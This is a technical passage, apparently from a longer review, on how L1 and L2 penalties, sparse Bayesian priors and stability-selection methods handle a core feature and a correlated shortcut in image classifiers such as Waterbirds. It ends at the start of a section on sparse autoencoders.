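All three penalties did far better than no penalty, but their ranking is uncertain because the standard errors in the new environment are around 4. L1 set about two-thirds of the shortcut coefficients to zero, along with about half of the core ones. It removed shortcuts more often because they had no direct link to the label in this simulation, but the difference was too small to treat a zero as a sign that a feature was a shortcut.

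*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) compares L1 and L2 penalties on a network's weights with other training choices, including the learning rate, which is the size of the step that training takes after each batch of examples. In ResNet-18 networks, large learning rates matched or outperformed L1, L2, batch size, momentum and two specialised training methods at combining accuracy on unbiased test data, use of core features and ease of pruning. Combining large learning rates with L1 or L2 could improve the balance further.

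Their explanation centres on the examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Networks learn the shortcut first, and large steps make the scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confidently wrong about these examples. Suppose they make up 2.5% of the data, as in two of the datasets, and the network follows the shortcut with the same margin on every example. With logistic loss, they account for about 10% of the total loss at a margin of 1 and 95% at a margin of 5. Training then pushes the network strongly away from the shortcut.

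This suggests that a weight penalty could do harm, because smaller weights tend to mean smaller margins, which would give the rare examples that contradict the shortcut less influence on training. The drop in worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues saw on Waterbirds with a very strong L2 penalty is consistent with this, although neither study tested the explanation for L1. Barsbey and colleagues also concentrate on datasets in which the core feature predicts every training label. A network that stops using the shortcut can then still fit all the data, which it could not do if the core feature were right only 90% of the time.

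Weight penalties seem to work better when the shortcut is rare. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* planted an artificial pattern in 1 to 100 training images and then varied the strength of an L2 penalty. A suitable strength made the networks less sensitive to the pattern with little loss of accuracy. Adding random noise to the inputs had the same effect. Limiting the size of the gradients helped only when it also reduced accuracy. None of the methods removed the dependence completely.

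An L1 penalty discourages a network from using large weights to fit a few examples. If those examples contain a planted pattern, the penalty suppresses the shortcut. On Waterbirds, however, the few unusual examples are the ones that show that the background is unreliable, so the penalty can preserve the shortcut by making them harder to fit.

An L2 penalty can also distort comparisons between methods. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) studied methods that learn from masks, in which people mark the parts of an image that a classifier should ignore. On a dataset with planted decoys, the worst-group accuracy of the methods that used weight decay (an L2 penalty on the network's weights) hardly changed with the share of training images that had masks, and depended much more on the strength of the weight decay. A developer who adds an L1 penalty and sees worst-group accuracy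 rise should therefore check whether a well-tuned L2 penalty would have done the same.

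## What a Laplace prior implies when the whole posterior is kept

Each sparse fit so far has produced a single set of coefficients. Under a Laplace prior, the L1 fit is only the peak of the posterior, and other sets of coefficients may fit the training data almost as well while weighting the shortcut quite differently. A developer can draw many sets of coefficients from the posterior and average their predictions. The variation among those predictions shows how much uncertainty remains after fitting the training data.

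### A sparse peak in a posterior that is not sparse

Under a Laplace prior, coefficients are exactly zero only at the peak of the posterior. *A Bayesian Lasso based Sparse Learning Model* (2019) notes that almost none of the coefficients sampled from the posterior are zero, so the sampled model doesn't select variables.

Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2014), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, proved that the posterior can be far from the truth even when its peak is close. They considered n coefficients with one noisy measurement of each, and set λ to about √(2 log n), a standard choice for the lasso. Suppose n is 10,000, the noise has variance one, and every true coefficient is zero. Then λ is 4.3, and the L1 fit usually gets all 10,000 coefficients exactly right. A typical draw from the posterior puts each coefficient about 0.3 away from zero, for a total Euclidean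 distance of about 33 from the truth. Castillo and colleagues call this posterior "a useless object". A single λ can't be both large enough to push coefficients to zero and small enough to leave room for real effects.

The same conflict arises in a last-layer fit, where a penalty chosen to give a short list of features rarely corresponds to a reasonable prior belief about the coefficients. The L1 objective in the previous section used the mean squared error, whereas the log-likelihood sums the squared errors over all N examples. With noise variance σ², a Laplace prior with parameter λ therefore corresponds to a penalty of λσ²/N. For 5,000 examples and a noise variance of one, a penalty of 0.1 requires λ = 500. The average size of a coefficient under that prior is 0.002, which is implausibly small for a feature that matches the label in 90% of images.

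### Two features that are identical in training

Suppose that a core feature c and a shortcut s have the same value in every training example. The score is then

b_c·c + b_s·s = (b_c + b_s)·c,

so the training data can determine the sum m = b_c + b_s but contain no information about how to split it. If the shortcut reverses at test time, s = −c and the score becomes d·c, where d = b_c − b_s. Everything the model predicts about reversed examples therefore depends on the distribution of d given m, which comes entirely from the prior.

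For the Laplace prior, |b_c| + |b_s| equals the larger of |m| and |d|, so

p(d | m) ∝ exp(−λ·max(|m|, |d|)).

This density is flat from d = −m to d = m and has exponential tails outside that range. For positive m, the density is the same whether the model uses only the core feature, only the shortcut, or any mixture of the two. The flat part contains a share λm/(1 + λm) of the probability. The rest is in the tails, where one coefficient is larger than m and the other is negative. Every point on the flat part is also an optimal L1 fit, so the lasso's choice between duplicates is arbitrary.

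A Gaussian prior with variance v gives d a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2v, whatever m is, so the most probable split is even. A prior that mixes L1 and L2 terms also peaks at the even split, because the L2 term breaks the tie between splits that the Laplace prior leaves. *Grouping Priors and the Bayesian Elastic Net* (2010) looks for priors with this kind of grouping effect.

Two other priors favour one feature or the other. Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, describe both:

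- **Spike-and-slab.** Each coefficient is exactly zero with probability 1 − π and otherwise comes from a wide distribution, the slab.
- **Horseshoe.** Each coefficient has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ·λ_j, where λ_j has its own heavy-tailed (half-Cauchy) prior. A small τ pulls every coefficient towards zero, while the heavy tails let a few escape.

A spike-and-slab prior puts most of the probability on exactly two solutions, d = m and d = −m. The horseshoe density has an infinitely high peak at zero, so p(d | m) also peaks at these two solutions, but some probability remains between them. For m = 1, the four priors compare as follows.

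| Prior on each coefficient | Average score when the shortcut reverses (c = 1) | Standard deviation | Probability that one coefficient is within 0.1 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 18% |
| Laplace, variance 1 | 0 | 1.27 | 22% |
| Horseshoe, τ = 0.1 | 0 | 1.02 | 65% |
| Spike-and-slab, π = 0.1, slab variance 1 | 0 | 1.02 | 96% |

On examples like the training data, all four priors give a score of 1 with no spread. When the shortcut is reversed, the average score is zero because each prior treats the two features alike, and half the posterior predicts the wrong class. If the shortcut is absent at test time (s = 0) instead of reversed, the average score is 0.5 and the standard deviations are half as large.

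The MAP estimates show none of this uncertainty. On reversed examples, the Gaussian MAP fit gives a score of 0 and the L1 fit gives some value between −1 and 1. The spike-and-slab posterior is the easiest to interpret, because it puts about 48% of its probability on the core feature alone, 48% on the shortcut alone and 5% on both.

People often summarise such a posterior by each feature's inclusion probability, the chance that its coefficient isn't zero. Here the probability is 52% for each feature, although at least one of them certainly matters. With three identical features it falls to 37% each, so a rule that keeps features above 50% would discard all three. The problem also affects features that are correlated but not identical. *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* (2018) examines two correlated predictors and finds that, once the first is in the model, the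 inclusion probability of the second can fall sharply. How far it falls depends on the slab. A developer should therefore look at the coefficients of correlated features together.

The theory that supports spike-and-slab priors doesn't cover duplicate features either. Castillo and colleagues prove that such a prior can identify the correct sparse model, but their proof requires that no small set of features be close to linearly dependent, and two identical features are exactly dependent.

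### When the posterior gives no warning

A wide posterior indicates that the data didn't determine how to divide the weight between the features, not that either one is a shortcut. For the earlier pair of a 90% core feature and a 95% shortcut, the unpenalised coefficients were 0.32 and 0.67, so when the two disagree, the score favours the shortcut by 0.36. With 4,795 images, as in Waterbirds, and normal noise, the standard deviation of that score is about 0.014, so any reasonable prior would have almost no effect on it.

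When the shortcut is a better predictor than the core feature, nearly all of the posterior is concentrated on models that use the shortcut, which the lasso also selects. Keeping the whole posterior is therefore least informative in this case, and most informative when the shortcut and the core feature are almost inseparable.

### Bayesian networks on changed data

A further difficulty with neural networks is that a weight that had no effect in training can affect predictions later. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues studied this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), using Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks drawn from a posterior over the weights. They drew the networks by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle moving over the posterior and, given enough time, samples from it accurately.

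One striking example is a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The Bayesian average was more than five points more accurate than the MAP network on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated ones it reached 44% accuracy and the MAP network reached 69%. The original experiment, reported in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), used a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5, so the result is not about sparsity.

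The sampler may not have fully converged. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compared the separate HMC runs and found that their accuracy differed by up to 8% on some corruptions. This variation makes the exact figure less certain, but it is too small to explain a gap of 25 points.

Izmailov and colleagues tested the Laplace prior in their experiments with smaller networks on MNIST. A convolutional network with this prior did no better than guessing when the test images were brightened or covered with artificial fog, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90%. The researchers also tried Gaussian and two other families of priors, and none matched the MAP network on every corruption. But that MAP network used weight decay, an L2 penalty, so the experiments don't show how the Laplace posterior compares with a MAP fit under the same Laplace prior.

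They explain this using pixels near the edge of the image, which are black in every training digit. The weights on these pixels are always multiplied by zero during training, so the data can't affect them, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each sampled network therefore has random weights there. If noise makes those pixels nonzero at test time, the random weights disturb the prediction. In the MAP network, the prior has pushed the same weights to zero, so the noise has no effect.

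The same argument applies to any linear dependence among the inputs, meaning any weighted sum of them that is constant throughout the training data. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior along that direction equals the prior. Identical features are a special case, because c − s is always zero. With a Laplace prior, the result holds for black pixels but not exactly for identical features, because the range of d depends on m.

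The danger is smaller for a last layer on frozen features. Izmailov and colleagues show that in linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the average prediction equals the MAP prediction, and only the spread differs. In a deeper network, the random weights pass through nonlinear units, which can also shift the average.

Cruder approximations to the posterior can be more robust than accurate sampling. On noisy digits, a fully connected network scored 70.6% with MAP training and 43.2% with HMC. Mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior by treating the weights as independent, scored 62.5% on noisy digits and 68.9% on brightened digits, where it beat both other methods. Good results from an approximate Bayesian method are therefore weak evidence that the posterior itself is robust. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under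 distribution shift* (2026), which compares nine approximations for sleep scoring, repeats the warning that a more accurate posterior need not be more robust.

### An experiment with an actual shortcut

Corrupted images test whether a network tolerates new noise, not whether it relies on a shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues tested for reliance on a shortcut with Shift-MNIST, in which ten added pixels match the digit's class perfectly in training but not at test time.

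| Method | Accuracy, fully connected network | Accuracy, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Ensemble of ten MAP networks | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| Bayesian average, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Bayesian average, data-dependent prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

Here the Bayesian average with a Gaussian prior was more accurate than the MAP network, by almost 16 points in the convolutional case. This is possibly because the posterior includes networks that rely on the digit as well as networks that rely on the added pixels, so the average depends less on either. The ensemble did better still in the convolutional case, which suggests that combining different solutions matters more than sampling the posterior accurately. In the fully connected case, the Bayesian average was more accurate than MAP but assigned lower probability to the correct labels. The experiment didn't include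 a Laplace prior, so whether keeping the whole Laplace posterior would reduce reliance on this shortcut remains untested.

The data-dependent prior in the last row, called EmpCov, is the paper's remedy for corrupted images. It gives the first-layer weights a Gaussian prior with covariance

αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and ε is small. Along a direction in which the training inputs never vary, the prior variance is just ε, so sampled networks nearly ignore that direction. On noisy digits, this raised the accuracy of the convolutional Bayesian network from 32.7% to 58.3%. It does not use the labels.

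The duplicate example shows why EmpCov is a poor remedy for shortcuts. Two identical features never vary along c − s, so the prior variance of d is only 2ε. With ε = 0.0001, the score on reversed examples is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.014. The model splits the weight evenly, much as ridge does, and the wide spread that served as a warning is gone. EmpCov suppresses directions that were constant in training. This is sensible for noisy images, where those directions are mostly irrelevant, but for a shortcut, the constant direction is the one that separates it from the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues explain the poor result on Shift-MNIST differently: the added pixels vary a lot in training, so the prior allows them large weights.

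*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead uses a prior that depends on the test input as well as the training inputs, and that increases uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. This is closer to what a developer needs for a reversed shortcut, because it preserves uncertainty rather than removing it.

### Sparse Bayesian priors inside networks

Several methods use Bayesian priors to select a network's input features. Automatic relevance determination gives each feature its own prior variance and chooses the variances that make the training data most probable. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023) shows this method switching off an uninformative feature. In *Interpretable Outcome Prediction with Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks in Intensive Care* (2019), the first-layer weights on each input share a horseshoe scale,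 so they shrink together.

Switching off an uninformative feature is much easier than switching off a shortcut, which is informative in training. In a linear model with identical core and shortcut features, automatic relevance determination moves the tie from the weights to their prior variances, v_c and v_s. The probability of the training data depends only on v_c + v_s, so the data give no basis for choosing which variance to reduce. If the method happens to reduce v_c to zero, it drops the core feature, and the posterior shows no uncertainty about that feature's weight.

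The more relevant tests with correlated features come from linear regression. *Variable Selection Using Shrinkage Priors* (2015) reports better selection under high collinearity when its procedure uses the horseshoe prior. But selection here means recovering the features that generated the training labels, and these can include a shortcut. In neural networks, a prior on weights is also hard to interpret when there are far more weights than the network needs, as *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

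Sampling is also harder with these priors. *Bayesian Variable Selection in Multivariate Regression Under Collinearity in the Design Matrix* (2025) notes that spike-and-slab posteriors have many separate peaks in high dimensions. The duplicate example has two main peaks, and a sampler that stays at the first one it finds will select a single feature and overstate the probability that it is the right one. Running the sampler from several different starting points is a basic check.

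### Choosing between the peak and the posterior

Sampling a whole network is rarely practical. The ResNet-20 run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data. A last layer on frozen features has far fewer weights to sample, and a developer can reduce the work further by sampling only the weights on a group of correlated features that includes a suspected shortcut.

The L1 fit is still the better tool for getting a short list of features, since the Laplace posterior doesn't produce one, but the posterior is useful for checking that list. If the sum of two coefficients is stable across draws while their difference varies widely, the training data haven't determined which feature to use, and the developer shouldn't treat the L1 fit's choice between them as a finding. A classifier can also use this spread to withhold a prediction when the two features disagree.

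Labelled examples in which the two features disagree can settle the choice. With the Gaussian prior in the table and a noise variance of one, ten such examples reduce the standard deviation of d from 1.41 to 0.31. More draws from the same posterior won't settle it, and neither will another prior that treats the two features alike.

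## Measuring and reducing arbitrary selection among correlated features

Most developers fit a model with an L1 penalty once and read the list of selected features. When two features carry almost the same signal, the list often includes only one of them and doesn't show that the other could have replaced it. If one is a core feature and the other a shortcut, the classifier's behavior on new data can depend on details of the solver or chance variation in the sample.

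### Exact duplicates and near-duplicates

When a core feature and a shortcut are identical in training, as in the earlier example, every non-negative split of the same total weight between them is an optimal L1 fit. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with a ±1 label and λ = 0.2, that total is 0.6 under the squared-error objective used earlier. The solutions form a segment from (0.6, 0) to (0, 0.6), and which one the developer sees depends on the solver. The last column gives the score for an image in which the core feature is 1 and the shortcut has reversed to −1.

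| Solver, starting from zero | Core | Shortcut | Score after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent, core feature first | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Coordinate descent, shortcut first | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Proximal gradient descent (all coefficients at once) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Coordinate descent gives the first feature a coefficient of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The other feature's covariance with the residual is then 0.2, no larger than λ, so its coefficient stays at zero. Column order in the data file therefore determines whether the classifier relies on the background. Rerunning the code gives the same result, which can make the choice seem less arbitrary than it is.

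This case is easy to detect. A developer can shuffle the columns and refit, or compute each feature's smallest and largest coefficients across all optimal solutions. Here the range is 0 to 0.6 for both features. A feature whose range excludes zero appears in every optimal solution.

Now suppose that the two features disagree on just three of 5,000 images. Both take the values ±1, the classes are the same size, and each feature is right about 90% of the time. The solution is now unique, and while both coefficients are positive, it satisfies

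b_core − b_shortcut = (r_core − r_shortcut)/(1 − ρ),

where r is each feature's correlation with the label in the sample and ρ is their correlation with each other. For features like these, the right-hand side is the share of the disagreeing images on which the core feature is right, minus the share on which the shortcut is right. At λ = 0.2, three images settle the matter.

| Disagreeing images that the core feature gets right | Core | Shortcut |
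|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.60 |

One mislabelled photograph can move most of the weight from the core feature to the shortcut. Only a different sample of images would reveal this. Shuffling the columns won't, because every solver that converges returns the same answer. With 50,000 images and the same rate of disagreement, 30 images would decide between the two features instead of three, so chance would matter much less.

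### Two proxies for one signal

Statisticians had long observed that the lasso tends to select one feature from a highly correlated group. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, gave what they believe is the first precise proof. Their label depends on a hidden signal Z and a directly observed feature X₃:

y = β_Z·Z + X₃ + ε.

The developer doesn't see Z, only two noisy copies of it, or proxies:

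X₁ = Z + ζ₁ and X₂ = Z + ζ₂.

All the variables on the right are independent and normal. Z and X₃ each have variance 1, and β_Z is slightly larger than 1, so the hidden signal matters more than X₃. The noise in the proxies has variance 10/√(n log n), where n is the number of examples, so the proxies become more alike as the sample grows.

Theorem 1 follows the regularisation path as λ falls. For β_Z in a suitable interval just above 1 and n large enough, the first two features to enter are X₁ and then X₃ with probability at least

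½ − C·(log n)^(3/2)/n^(1/4),

where C depends on the variance of the label. By symmetry, the same bound holds for X₂ and then X₃. In a large sample, then, the lasso almost always selects one proxy followed by the direct feature, and each proxy has about an even chance of being the one.

The reason is the same as in the three-image example. Once X₁ has a non-zero coefficient, the covariance of X₂ with the residual falls almost as fast as that of X₁. X₃ is independent of both, so its covariance with the residual doesn't change, and λ reaches that value before it reaches the covariance of X₂.

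The theorem covers a narrow case, because the interval for β_Z shrinks towards 1 as n grows. At 10,000 examples, the fraction (log n)^(3/2)/n^(1/4) is still about 2.8, so the bound is uninformative unless C is small. Faletto and Bien's simulations are better evidence about samples of ordinary size.

### Stability selection and split votes

If another sample might change the list, an obvious response is to imitate other samples. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed this in 2010 under the name *stability selection*. In a later version by Shah and Samworth, the steps are:

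1. Split the training examples at random into two halves.
2. Fit the lasso to each half with the same λ, and record which features get non-zero coefficients.
3. Repeat with new random splits, for example 100 times.
4. For each feature, compute the selection proportion, the share of all these fits that selected it.
5. Keep the features whose proportion reaches a threshold, such as 0.75.

Stability selection is good at removing features that are selected by chance. Let θ be a low selection probability and τ a threshold above ½. Among features whose selection probability is at most θ, the expected number kept is at most θ/(2τ − 1) times the average number that a single half-sample fit selects. If each fit selects 30 of 2,048 deep features and τ is 0.75, stability selection keeps on average fewer than one feature whose selection probability is 30/2,048 or less.

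Stability selection works badly when features are near-duplicates. Faletto and Bien show that, in the setting of Theorem 1, the selection proportions of X₁ and X₂, two proxies for the strongest signal in the data, tend to ½, while that of the less important X₃ tends to 1. With a threshold of 0.75, stability selection keeps X₃ and drops both proxies, losing that signal. Shah and Samworth described such features as splitting the vote. With q equally good proxies, each one's selection proportion tends towards 1/q.

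Faletto and Bien simulated this 1,000 times with 200 examples and 100 features:

- 10 proxies, each with a correlation of 0.9 with a hidden signal whose coefficient is 1.5;
- 10 weak features, independent of each other, with coefficients falling from 1 to 0.32;
- 80 noise features.

Each proxy accounts for about 1.8 times as much of the label's variance as the strongest weak feature, so any one of them would have been the best single choice for prediction. Yet in the plotted example, the proxies had lower selection proportions than many of the weak features. Stability selection tended to leave out every proxy, and it predicted worse than the plain lasso for most model sizes. It was also the most stable method at most model sizes, because it left out the proxies and selected the weak features in order of strength.

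This could mislead a search for shortcuts. Suppose ten deep features respond to plumage and only one responds to the background. Different runs select different plumage features, so each is selected less often, while every selection of the background falls on the same feature. Stability selection could then drop the plumage features and keep the background feature, even if plumage predicts the label better.

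### Scores that miss the problem

Several papers summarise the refits in a single number, which Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown proposed. Let p be the number of features, q the average number selected, and s_j² the variance across refits of a variable that is 1 when the fit selects feature j and 0 when it doesn't. Then

stability = 1 − Σ_j s_j² / [q(1 − q/p)].

The score is 1 if every refit selects the same features and about 0 if the refits select at random. It can be close to 1 even when the refits disagree on the one choice that matters. Suppose that each refit selects the same 29 of 2,048 deep features, plus either a core feature or its shortcut with equal probability. The selection indicators for the core feature and the shortcut each have a variance of 0.25, but the score is still 0.98.

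A table of how often each pair of features appears together is more useful here. If two features each appear in half of the refits but never together, they are probably substitutes, because unrelated features selected that often would appear together in about a quarter of the refits.

Significance tests can mislead in a similar way. *Inference for feature selection using the Lasso with high-dimensional data* (Brink-Jensen and Ekstrøm, 2014) shuffles the labels many times, refits the lasso each time, and compares the k-th largest coefficient in the real data with the k-th largest in the shuffled data. This tests whichever feature ranks k-th rather than a specific feature chosen in advance. In the paper's simulations, the test detected a signal more often when the relevant feature belonged to a group of ten correlated features than when it stood alone. A small p-value is therefore good evidence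 of a signal somewhere in the group, but little evidence that the selected feature is the relevant one.

### Why sparsity and stability conflict

A better solver cannot entirely remove the difficulty. A learning method has *uniform stability* β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any test point by at most β. For ridge regression on m examples, β shrinks in proportion to 1/m. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that for the lasso, β need not shrink at all as m grows.

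Their proof duplicates every feature and adds one example. In a small version, a core feature and a shortcut are equal in every training image except one, where the core feature is 0, the shortcut is 1 and the target is 0. A fit that uses only the core feature, with a coefficient of 0.6, predicts this image perfectly and is optimal. Without this image, a fit that uses only the shortcut is just as good on the remaining images. If the solver returns the shortcut fit, the prediction for the removed image changes from 0 to 0.6, however many other images there are. The removed image plays the same role as a photograph of a waterbird on land, which training sets tend to lack.

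*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) extends the result from the lasso to sparse algorithms in general. This is a worst-case result, since the data may contain exact duplicates and the lasso proof assumes that the solver returns the less favorable of two tied solutions. It also concerns the loss on the worst possible test point, whereas the stability score above compares lists of features.

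The lasso proof relies only on the fact that a fit can leave a redundant copy of a feature unused. The elastic net lacks this property because it gives identical features equal coefficients, so it can set many coefficients to zero and still be uniformly stable without contradicting the proof. Developers therefore have to choose between selecting a single feature from each correlated group, with some arbitrariness, and getting a longer but stable list.

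### Keeping correlated features together

Zou and Hastie, who introduced the elastic net in 2005, called its treatment of correlated features the *grouping effect*. With the penalty from Wong and colleagues' procedure and a label of variance one, two coefficients of the same sign satisfy

|b_i − b_j| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) / (λ(1 − α)).

As the features become identical, ρ approaches 1 and the coefficients must become equal. Even a small L2 penalty has some effect. In the three-image example, when the core feature is right on all three images, the lasso gives coefficients of 0.60 and 0. An elastic net with α = 0.99 gives 0.49 and 0.11, and one with α = 0.5 gives 0.34 and 0.33.

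The elastic net's drawback is a longer list of features. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports simulations with 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, in which an ideal selection would contain 210 features. The elastic net, tuned by cross-validation, kept about 959. It found 98% of the ideal features (its recall), but only 21% of the features it kept were among them (its precision). The lasso kept 96 features, with a recall of 26% and a precision of 58%. A developer who fixes α at 0.99 should get a much shorter list than the elastic net produced here, but a weaker grouping effect.

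Faletto and Bien's own remedy is to count selections by group. *Cluster stability selection* needs a division of the features into clusters, which can come from knowledge of the data or from an ordinary clustering algorithm. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw B random pairs of half-samples, A_b and A′_b, and fit the lasso to each half.
2. Compute each feature's selection proportion.
3. For each cluster C, compute the share of fits that selected at least one member:

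   Θ(C) = (1/2B) Σ_b [1{a fit on A_b selects a member of C} + 1{a fit on A′_b selects a member of C}],

   where 1{…} is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.
4. Keep the clusters for which Θ(C) reaches the threshold.
5. Replace each kept cluster with a weighted average of its members, and fit the final model to these averages.

The weights in the last step can be equal, proportional to the selection proportions, or placed entirely on the member selected most often. In the two-proxy example, the cluster {X₁, X₂} has a selection proportion close to 1, although each member's is about ½.

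Averaging proxies also reduces noise. If a proxy is Z plus noise of variance 0.1, one proxy leaves about 9% of the hidden signal's variance unexplained, and the average of ten leaves about 1%. In the simulation with ten proxies, keeping only the most selected member of each cluster predicted better than stability selection or the lasso, and averaging predicted better still. Faletto and Bien also predicted the flowering time of 1,058 thale cress plants from 1,000 genetic markers, and the most accurate model used weights proportional to the selection proportions.

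Averaging the features in a correlated cluster is a good idea if they all measure the same thing. If the cluster contains a core feature and a shortcut, averaging them leaves the classifier half dependent on the shortcut. Putting all the weight on the most frequently selected feature makes the choice between them arbitrary again.

Another option is to report several models. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) describes four features, where X₁ and X₃ carry the signal, X₂ nearly copies X₁, and X₄ nearly copies X₃. One model with all four would be redundant, so the paper argues for four models: {X₁, X₃}, {X₁, X₄}, {X₂, X₃} and {X₂, X₄}. This suits shortcut detection because a developer can test each model on images where a feature and its near copy differ. But the number of models doubles with each correlated pair, so ten pairs give 1,024.

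### Making the lasso repeat its choice

Some developers do want one feature per group, and want it to be the same one each time. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, achieve this by penalising the features unequally. They first rank all features with a ridge-type fit, which takes the correlations into account, and then multiply the penalty on the feature ranked r by

w(r) = 1 − 1/r.

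The top feature has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty, and the tenth has 90% of it. When two correlated features are nearly tied, these unequal penalties favour the same one in every subsample.

In simulations with 100 examples and 1,000 features in five highly correlated groups, the Stable Lasso reached a median stability of 0.75. It also had a better F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) than the plain, adaptive and randomised versions of the lasso at every threshold. On real data with 60 mice and 22,575 genes, the highest stability rose from 0.054 with the lasso to 0.85 with the Stable Lasso.

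Part of that rise follows from the design, because Nouraie and colleagues compute the weights once, from the full data set, and reuse them in every subsample. The top-ranked gene has no penalty, so practically every fit selects it, whether or not it matters. They warn that badly chosen fixed weights can stabilise the selection of irrelevant features. This happened in one of their comparisons, where an adaptive lasso that took its weights from an initial lasso fit was the most stable method but made very inaccurate selections.

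A second proposal changes the features instead of the penalty. Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025), in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, use three steps:

1. Order the features by how well they predict the label, using the same kind of ranking.
2. Go through them in that order, subtracting from each feature whatever the earlier ones can predict and rescaling the remainder (the Gram–Schmidt process).
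3. Run stability selection on the remainders.

The remainders are uncorrelated, so they no longer substitute for one another. If every relevant feature comes before the irrelevant ones that correlate with it, the new features also satisfy the irrepresentable condition. Stability rose from about 0.2 to 0.75 on a data set about vitamin production in bacteria, with 71 samples and 4,088 genes, and from about 0.15 to 0.63 on a data set with 120 rats and 3,083 gene probes.

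Selection now depends on the order of the features, because whatever two correlated features share is attributed to the earlier one. Nouraie and colleagues tested this by leaving out the ordering step in a simulation where the relevant feature came last in each group. Selection was still more stable than with the plain lasso, but the F1-score was zero at every threshold because the method consistently selected the wrong features.

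### Looking for subsets where the correlation breaks

Liu and Zhang's method is the closest of the recent proposals to the shortcut problem. They call correlated features *truly redundant* if one can always stand in for another, and *falsely redundant* if the correlation is an artefact of the data set, for instance of how somebody collected it. A core feature and its shortcut are falsely redundant in this sense. Resampling doesn't help to tell the two kinds apart, as Liu and Zhang point out, because random subsamples reproduce the correlations of the full data. Their method, the Accept-Reject Lasso, looks for unusual subsets instead:

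1. Fit the lasso to all the data.
2. Link every pair of features whose correlation exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.8, and treat each connected set as a group.
3. Cluster the examples, using the groups that separate them well.
4. Fit the lasso within each cluster of examples.
5. If two or more features from one group appear together in enough of these fits, add them to the original selection.

In the simulation described above, this raised the lasso's F1-score from 0.354 to 0.495. Recall doubled to 52%, precision fell to 48%, and the number of selected features rose from 96 to 227, close to the ideal 210. The gain on real data was much smaller. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the method added five features to the lasso's 54 and reduced the normalised error from 0.3575 to 0.3571 on one random split, a difference that could easily be chance.

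The theory behind the method is also weak. Liu and Zhang prove that some threshold can separate the two kinds of group, given enough subsets. But they assume most of what needs proving, which is that the lasso selects falsely redundant features together more often than truly redundant ones.

A more basic problem with using the method against shortcuts is that it only adds features. Any shortcut the first fit selected stays in the model, and later steps can add shortcuts that the first fit dropped. In the simulations, adding the falsely redundant features was correct because they all had real effects on the label. Clustering the examples could also fail on a data set like Waterbirds. If the correlated features are the ones that predict the label, each cluster may contain almost only landbirds or almost only waterbirds, leaving little variation in the label for fitting a model within the cluster.

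### Can a shortcut be stable?

When a shortcut predicts better than the core feature, the L1 fit selects the shortcut instead in nearly every sample. In the earlier example, with a 95% shortcut, a 90% core feature and λ = 0.7, the fit keeps only the shortcut. Sampling noise almost never changes this result with about 2,400 images, which is half of the Waterbirds training set. The selection proportions are therefore practically 1 for the shortcut and 0 for the core feature, and the stability score is close to perfect.

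Methods that rank features by how well they predict the training labels favour the shortcut even more. For the same pair, each method drops the two features at these values of λ:

| Method | Core feature drops out at | Shortcut drops out at |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Stable Lasso | 0.30 | never |
| Variable decorrelation | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Elastic net, α = 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.80 |

The shortcut ranks first, so the Stable Lasso doesn't penalise it. Decorrelation assigns everything the two features share to the shortcut and leaves the core feature with a remainder whose correlation with the label is only 0.22. The elastic net's values are higher partly because only half of its λ goes to the L1 penalty, but it also keeps both features over more of the path than the lasso does.

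A selection proportion near 1 shows that the choice isn't due to sampling noise, but it gives no reason to think the feature is legitimate. A proportion near ½ is a useful warning that a substitute may exist, though it doesn't identify which of the two is the shortcut. Some core features are unstable, as are some shortcuts, so a developer who deletes all unstable features will remove both kinds.

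Grouping is more useful for this purpose because it shows the competing features together. Someone who sees features for webbed feet and water in the same group can decide which to keep, using knowledge that the training labels don't contain. Whether such features are grouped depends on the correlation cut-off. On the Waterbirds training set, perfect detectors of the bird and the background would have a correlation of 0.87. A cut-off of 0.8 would group them, but a cut-off of 0.9 would separate them, so nobody would be prompted to compare them.

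If looking at the features doesn't settle the matter, labelled images where they disagree might, and the Waterbirds training set has 240 of them.

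## Finding shortcuts with sparse autoencoders

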